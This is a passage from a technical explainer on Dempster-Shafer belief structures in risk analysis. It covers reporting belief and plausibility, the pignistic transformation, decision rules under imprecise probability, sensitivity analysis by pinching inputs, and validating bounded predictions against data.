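| 0.3 | 325.4 to 334.6 |
| 0.2 | 317 to 325.4 |

The plausibility that the average exceeds 340 milliseconds is 0.5, because only the first focal element contains such values. The belief is 0, because that element also gives full membership to values below 340. The vague time constant makes each fuzzy set extend far below the durations in the table, and this spread is much larger than the differences between the three sets. The result therefore depends mainly on the membership function, which Chavarri and colleagues chose so that the model behaves realistically.

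Their second application uses 2,000 simulations of fluid flow around the hairs that crustaceans and insects use to smell. The output is the share of the oncoming fluid that passes through the array of hairs instead of around it. The angle of the array has a mass of 0.8 on 0 to 45 degrees, 0.18 on 45 to 90 and 0.02 on 90 to 180. For the interval from 0 to 45 degrees, the average share has full membership from 0.60 to 0.93. The fitted polynomial was off by 3.4 to 4.5 per cent in cross-validation.

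Chavarri and colleagues prove that an error bound like He and Hussaini's also holds for fuzzy focal elements, so the error in the output structure is no larger than the error in the polynomial. The proof assumes exact minima and maxima, but in practice they search a grid (only 10 × 10 points for the heart cell), which can miss them. They also assume that all the uncertain inputs are independent, which they acknowledge may not be true in living things.

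The fuzzy sets are a convenient way to enter nested intervals. An analyst could get the same belief and plausibility from an ordinary structure by cutting each fuzzy set into enough nested intervals and dividing its mass among them in proportion to the steps in membership.

A more serious limitation for safety questions is that the method bounds only an average. A heart cell whose durations are normal on average may still have some that are dangerously short. An analyst could draw random values, evaluate the fitted polynomial and count the outputs beyond a limit, but the proven error bound applies only to the average, not to this count.

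## Reading the result and deciding on it

Once every box has an output interval and a mass, the analyst adds up masses to get the belief and plausibility that the output exceeds a limit. Someone then has to interpret these two numbers correctly and use them to make a decision.

### Reporting belief and plausibility

In the test problem, the belief that y exceeds 1.7 is 0 and the plausibility is 0.18. An analyst could report, "The probability that y exceeds 1.7 is between 0 and 18 per cent, if a and b are independent and their sources deserve equal weight." The conditions belong in the sentence because other ways of pooling the sources give upper bounds from 0 to 0.947. It also helps to leave out the terms belief and plausibility, which many readers won't know, since methods of this kind still see limited use in operational risk management in many domains, according to *Methods for Uncertainty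 Representation in Risk Management*.

In the test problem, y can reach 2.0 even though the belief that it exceeds 1.7 is 0. The belief is 0 only because every box that gives values of y above 1.7 also gives values of 1.7 or less. To rule out failure, the analyst needs a plausibility of 0.

The plausibility of 0.18 is an upper bound and not a best estimate either. The probability is that high only if a and b always fall in the dangerous corner of each of the three boxes where the output can exceed 1.7. The midpoint, 0.09, has no better support, because the structure gives no reason to prefer one probability between 0 and 0.18 to another.

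Bounds for several limits tell the reader more than a single pair:

| Limit | Belief that y exceeds it | Plausibility that y exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1.7 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.03 |

If the engineers aren't sure that 1.7 is the right limit, the table shows how much a different limit would change the result. A system that could tolerate 1.9 would have a plausibility of failure of only 0.03.

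### The pignistic transformation

Some decision makers want one probability. Philippe Smets proposed a rule for producing it, the pignistic transformation, named after the Latin *pignus*, a stake in a bet. The rule spreads each mass evenly over its interval, which gives the density

p(x) = the sum of mᵢ / (uᵢ − lᵢ) over all intervals that contain x.

For the structure {([1, 4], 2/3), ([3, 6], 1/3)}, the density is 2/9 from 1 to 3, 1/3 from 3 to 4, and 1/9 from 4 to 6. The probability that X is at most 3.5 is 0.61, although the belief in that event is 0 and its plausibility is 1. The mean is 3.17, halfway between the lowest and highest means that the structure allows.

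Smets wanted people to keep their evidence as a belief function and convert it to a probability distribution only when they have to decide. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, reviews Smets's two arguments for the conversion rule. One is the betting argument that prices which break the rules of probability can lead to a guaranteed loss. This supports using some probability distribution, but not specifically the one obtained by spreading each mass evenly.

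The other argument is about averages. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two structures describes the evidence. Before the toss, the analyst's structure is the average of the two, and Smets argued that the betting probabilities should be the average of those the two structures give. If the rule must also treat all the values inside a focal element alike, it has to spread the element's mass evenly over them. But treating them alike is the principle of insufficient reason again, which intervals were meant to avoid. Denœux also finds the argument for averaging complex and in need of re-examination. He notes that Paul Snow disputed whether Smets's scheme avoids sure losses, and that Smets's reply never appeared in print.

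The even spread has a practical problem as well, because the answer depends on when the analyst applies it:

| Treatment of the test problem | Probability that y exceeds 1.7 |
|---|---|
| Spread the masses over the boxes, then propagate | 0.7% |
| Propagate, then spread the masses over the output intervals | 2.9% |
| Keep the bounds | 0 to 18% |

The box with a in [0.5, 1] and b in [0.6, 0.8] shows why. Its output interval for y is [1.049, 1.800], and 13 per cent of that interval lies above 1.7, but only 2.6 per cent of the box's area gives values of y above 1.7.

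Terejanu and colleagues found the same effect in their noise-driven system. Spreading the masses evenly over the two unknown constants gave a probability of 0.85 per cent that x is at most −0.5, while spreading them evenly over the final probability intervals gave 1.07 per cent. They prefer the second figure because the first method treats the constants as if they varied at random, which concentrates the results in a way the evidence doesn't justify. That criticism is fair, but the second method also assumes an even spread, just later in the calculation. About half of the gap between the figures comes from their overly wide probability intervals. Bounding the probability directly gives tighter intervals, which lower the second figure to about 0.95 per cent.

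Smets knew that the result depends on how finely one divides the possibilities, and told decision makers to choose this division, the "betting frame", first. Denœux calls the choice a critical design issue that people often overlook. He cites Nic Wilson's proof that the pignistic expectation ranges from the lower to the upper bound across all finer divisions. In the test problem, an analyst could therefore defend almost any probability between 0 and 18 per cent by choosing a suitable frame. Someone who sees only "0.7 per cent" cannot know this, which is why critics object that the transformation hides ignorance.

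### An index of ignorance

To make up for this, Terejanu and colleagues propose reporting an index next to the pignistic probability. It is the area between the cumulative plausibility and belief functions, divided by the distance from the lowest to the highest end point. The area equals the average width of the intervals, weighted by mass, so

index = (m₁(u₁ − l₁) + … + mₙ(uₙ − lₙ)) / (highest uᵢ − lowest lᵢ).

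The index is 1 for a plain interval and 0 for an ordinary distribution. They suggest using the pignistic probability if the index is low (for example, "less than 0.1"), and otherwise putting off the decision and gathering more evidence.

The reported index for the noise-driven system is 1.56 per cent, far below the threshold. But this is close to the average width of the four probability intervals, about 1.5 percentage points, before the division that the formula requires. Dividing by the range of the intervals, from 0.08 to 2.92 per cent, gives an index of about 0.54, far above the threshold. For y in the test problem, the index is 0.39.

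The figure of 0.1 is only an example and has no other support. Terejanu and colleagues say that the right threshold depends on how bad the consequences would be, and they leave the use of the index in decisions to later work.

The index can also fall when ignorance grows. If engineers are sure that a containment fails between 6 and 10 bar, they have a single interval with an index of 1. If they become less sure and move a mass of 0.1 to [4, 12], the average width rises from 4 to 4.4 bar, but the index drops to 0.55 because the total range has doubled. For a question about a limit, the gap between belief and plausibility is a better guide than the index.

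### Decision rules that keep the bounds

Suppose a failure, meaning y above 1.7, would cost 100, and strengthening the system for 2 would prevent it. If the engineers leave the system alone, the expected cost is 100 times the probability of failure, so it lies between 0 and 18. The rules disagree about what to do:

| Rule | Cost assigned to leaving it alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pignistic, masses spread over the boxes | 0.7 | Leave it |
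| Pignistic, masses spread over the output | 2.9 | Strengthen |
| Worst case | 18 | Strengthen |
| Mix with weight α on the worst case | 18α | Strengthen if α is above 0.11 |
| Interval dominance | 0 to 18 | No ranking |

The two pignistic figures lead to opposite decisions, so the choice of where to spread the masses can settle the matter without anyone noticing.

Decision theorists usually work with utility, a number for how desirable an outcome is. The worst-case rule picks the option whose expected utility has the highest lower bound. It suits decisions about rare and disastrous failures. However, under this rule the engineers pay 2 to prevent a failure whose probability may be zero, and a single source with very wide intervals can force that expense.

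The weighted mix, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, combines the worst case with the best case. The weight α on the worst case runs from 0 for an optimist to 1 for a pessimist. Jean-Yves Jaffray defended rules of this type with the axiom that a set of possible outcomes is better than another if both its worst case and its best case are better. Accepting this axiom along with the usual ones for expected utility means rejecting the pignistic rule, because only the worst and best outcomes in each set can then affect the decision.

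But the evidence doesn't determine α, so two careful engineers with the same structure can reach different decisions if one sets α to 0.05 and the other to 0.5. Denœux mentions a proposal to set α equal to a measure of ignorance, so that people become more cautious as they know less, but considers it weakly justified.

Another approach is to minimise regret, the amount by which an option falls short of the best one for the true state of affairs. Adding an option can change how this rule ranks the others, even if the rule doesn't choose the new one. In Denœux's example, an investor chooses among four stocks, knowing nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur. The second stock has the smallest maximum regret. When a fifth stock is added, the rule doesn't choose it, but now ranks the fourth stock above the second.

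Other rules may leave options unranked. Interval dominance ranks one option above another only if its worst expected result is at least as good as the other's best. This can be too cautious. Leaving the system alone costs between 0 and 18, and also buying a useless certificate for 1 raises the range to between 1 and 19. Because the ranges overlap, interval dominance doesn't rule out buying the certificate, even though it always adds 1 to the cost.

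Peter Walley's maximality rule avoids this by comparing options under the same distribution. The certificate makes the engineers worse off by exactly 1 whatever the probability of failure, so they reject it. E-admissibility is stricter, and keeps an option only if some single distribution makes it at least as good as all the others. For example, a half measure that costs 1.1 and halves the damage beats strengthening only if the probability of failure is below 1.8 per cent, and beats doing nothing only if it is above 2.2 per cent. Maximality keeps the half measure because neither alternative is better at every probability, but E-admissibility rejects it because it is never the best of the three.

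The better rules take more computation. For 100 options, interval dominance needs 200 expected values and maximality needs 9,900, while E-admissibility needs a linear program for each option. None of the three selects between strengthening and doing nothing for the engineers. This accurately reflects the evidence, but if nobody decides, nothing will be done. When the investor in Denœux's example has partial evidence about the scenarios, interval dominance keeps all four stocks and maximality keeps two, whereas the worst-case rule and every weighted mix select the same single stock.

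### Which knowledge is worth buying

If the bounds don't settle the decision, the engineers can pay for more evidence. Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, describe how to choose what to study. The analyst "pinches" one input, which means replacing it with a narrower version as if a study had already succeeded, and repeats the calculation. The benefit is

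reduction = 100% × (1 − uncertainty after / uncertainty before).

If a study of the test problem showed that a lies in [0.6, 0.9], the plausibility of failure would fall from 0.18 to 0.067, a reduction of 63 per cent. It would fall to 0 if a study showed that b lies in [0.4, 0.6].

Nobody knows beforehand what a study will find, however, and less welcome findings are possible:

| Finding | Mass | Plausibility that y exceeds 1.7 |
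|---|---|---|
| a in [0.1, 0.5] | 0.1 | 0 |
| a in [0.5, 1] | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| a in [0.6, 0.9] | 0.5 | 0.067 |
| b in one of its four lowest intervals | 0.633 | 0 |
| b in [0.6, 0.8] | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| b in [0.6, 1] | 0.067 | 0.9 |

For each parameter, the mass-weighted average of these plausibilities is again 0.18. A study therefore doesn't lower the plausibility on average, but it is worth paying for if it may change the decision.

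Engineers who follow the worst-case rule would strengthen the system at a cost of 2 without further study. If the masses are the chances of each finding, a study of b has a 63 per cent chance of making the strengthening unnecessary and saves 1.27 on average, compared with 10 per cent and 0.2 for a study of a. They should study b first and pay no more than 1.27 for it.

The ranking of the inputs depends on the measure of uncertainty. Ferson and Tucker often use the area between the cumulative belief and plausibility functions. By that measure, placing a in [0.6, 0.9] reduces the uncertainty about y by 11 per cent and placing b in [0.4, 0.6] reduces it by 3 per cent, which reverses the ranking. The area covers the whole range of y, but the engineers care only about values above 1.7.

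Ferson and Tucker warn that the result also depends on what the analyst pinches an input to, and that people with an interest in the outcome could exploit this. In one of their examples, which adds two numbers whose dependence is unknown, pinching the first number to a precise distribution reduced the uncertainty by 0 to 66 per cent, depending on the distribution. The reductions for separate inputs don't add up to 100 per cent, so they are not shares of the total uncertainty.

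Analysts can pinch assumptions as well as parameters. In the test problem, evidence that a and b are independent would cut the upper bound from 0.367 to 0.18. *Sensitivity Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty on Input Parameters and System Structure* (2021) extends sensitivity analysis to systems whose structure is also uncertain.

### Checking the predictions against data

A single measurement can rarely contradict probability bounds of 0 and 0.18. If a and b are fixed and someone measures y, both 1.2 and 1.8 are consistent with the structure. Only a value outside [0.692, 2.0] would refute it.

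Repeated trials are more informative if a and b vary from one system to the next. Suppose engineers test ten independent systems and five fail. If the failure probability were 0.18, five or more failures would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, so this result is strong evidence against the prediction. Ten tests without a failure would be weak evidence, because that would happen 14 per cent of the time even at a probability of 0.18.

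For a whole distribution of outputs, Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, measure the mismatch by an area. If the prediction is a single CDF, they take the area between it and the cumulative distribution of the data. If the prediction or the data come as bounds, they count only the parts where the two sets of bounds don't overlap:

mismatch = ∫ d(x) dx,

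where d(x) is the shortest distance between the predicted and observed ranges for the probability of a value at or below x. The result has the same units as the output, so engineers can read it as an error in degrees or newtons.

The prediction {([1, 4], 2/3), ([3, 6], 1/3)} requires at least two thirds of the values to be no higher than 4. If every observed value is 5, none are. For any threshold between 4 and 5, the share of observed values at or below it is therefore 2/3 too low. The mismatch is this shortfall times the width of the range, 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.67. If every observed value were 3.5, the mismatch would be 0.

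Ferson and colleagues choose the shortest distance because they see no reason to penalise a model for the imprecision of the measurement. For example, a prediction of 30 per cent agrees fully with an observation of "between 20 and 50 per cent". But the shortest distance can understate the model's error, which is risky when safety depends on the model. In one of their examples, with outputs on a scale from 0 to 10, the smallest mismatch consistent with the bounds is 0.07 and the largest is 3.0, so reporting only the smallest would leave out how wrong the model could be.

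The area also compares only cumulative functions, so data can have a mismatch of 0 and still contradict the Dempster-Shafer structure. An analyst interested in a particular range should check its belief and plausibility directly.

Wider bounds make a mismatch less likely. A prediction that a probability lies between 0 and 1 can never fail, and Ferson and colleagues accept that it is valid but not useful. They therefore keep validity separate from precision. An analyst should report the width of the predicted bounds together with the mismatch, because a modeller could otherwise pass every test by making the bounds wide enough.
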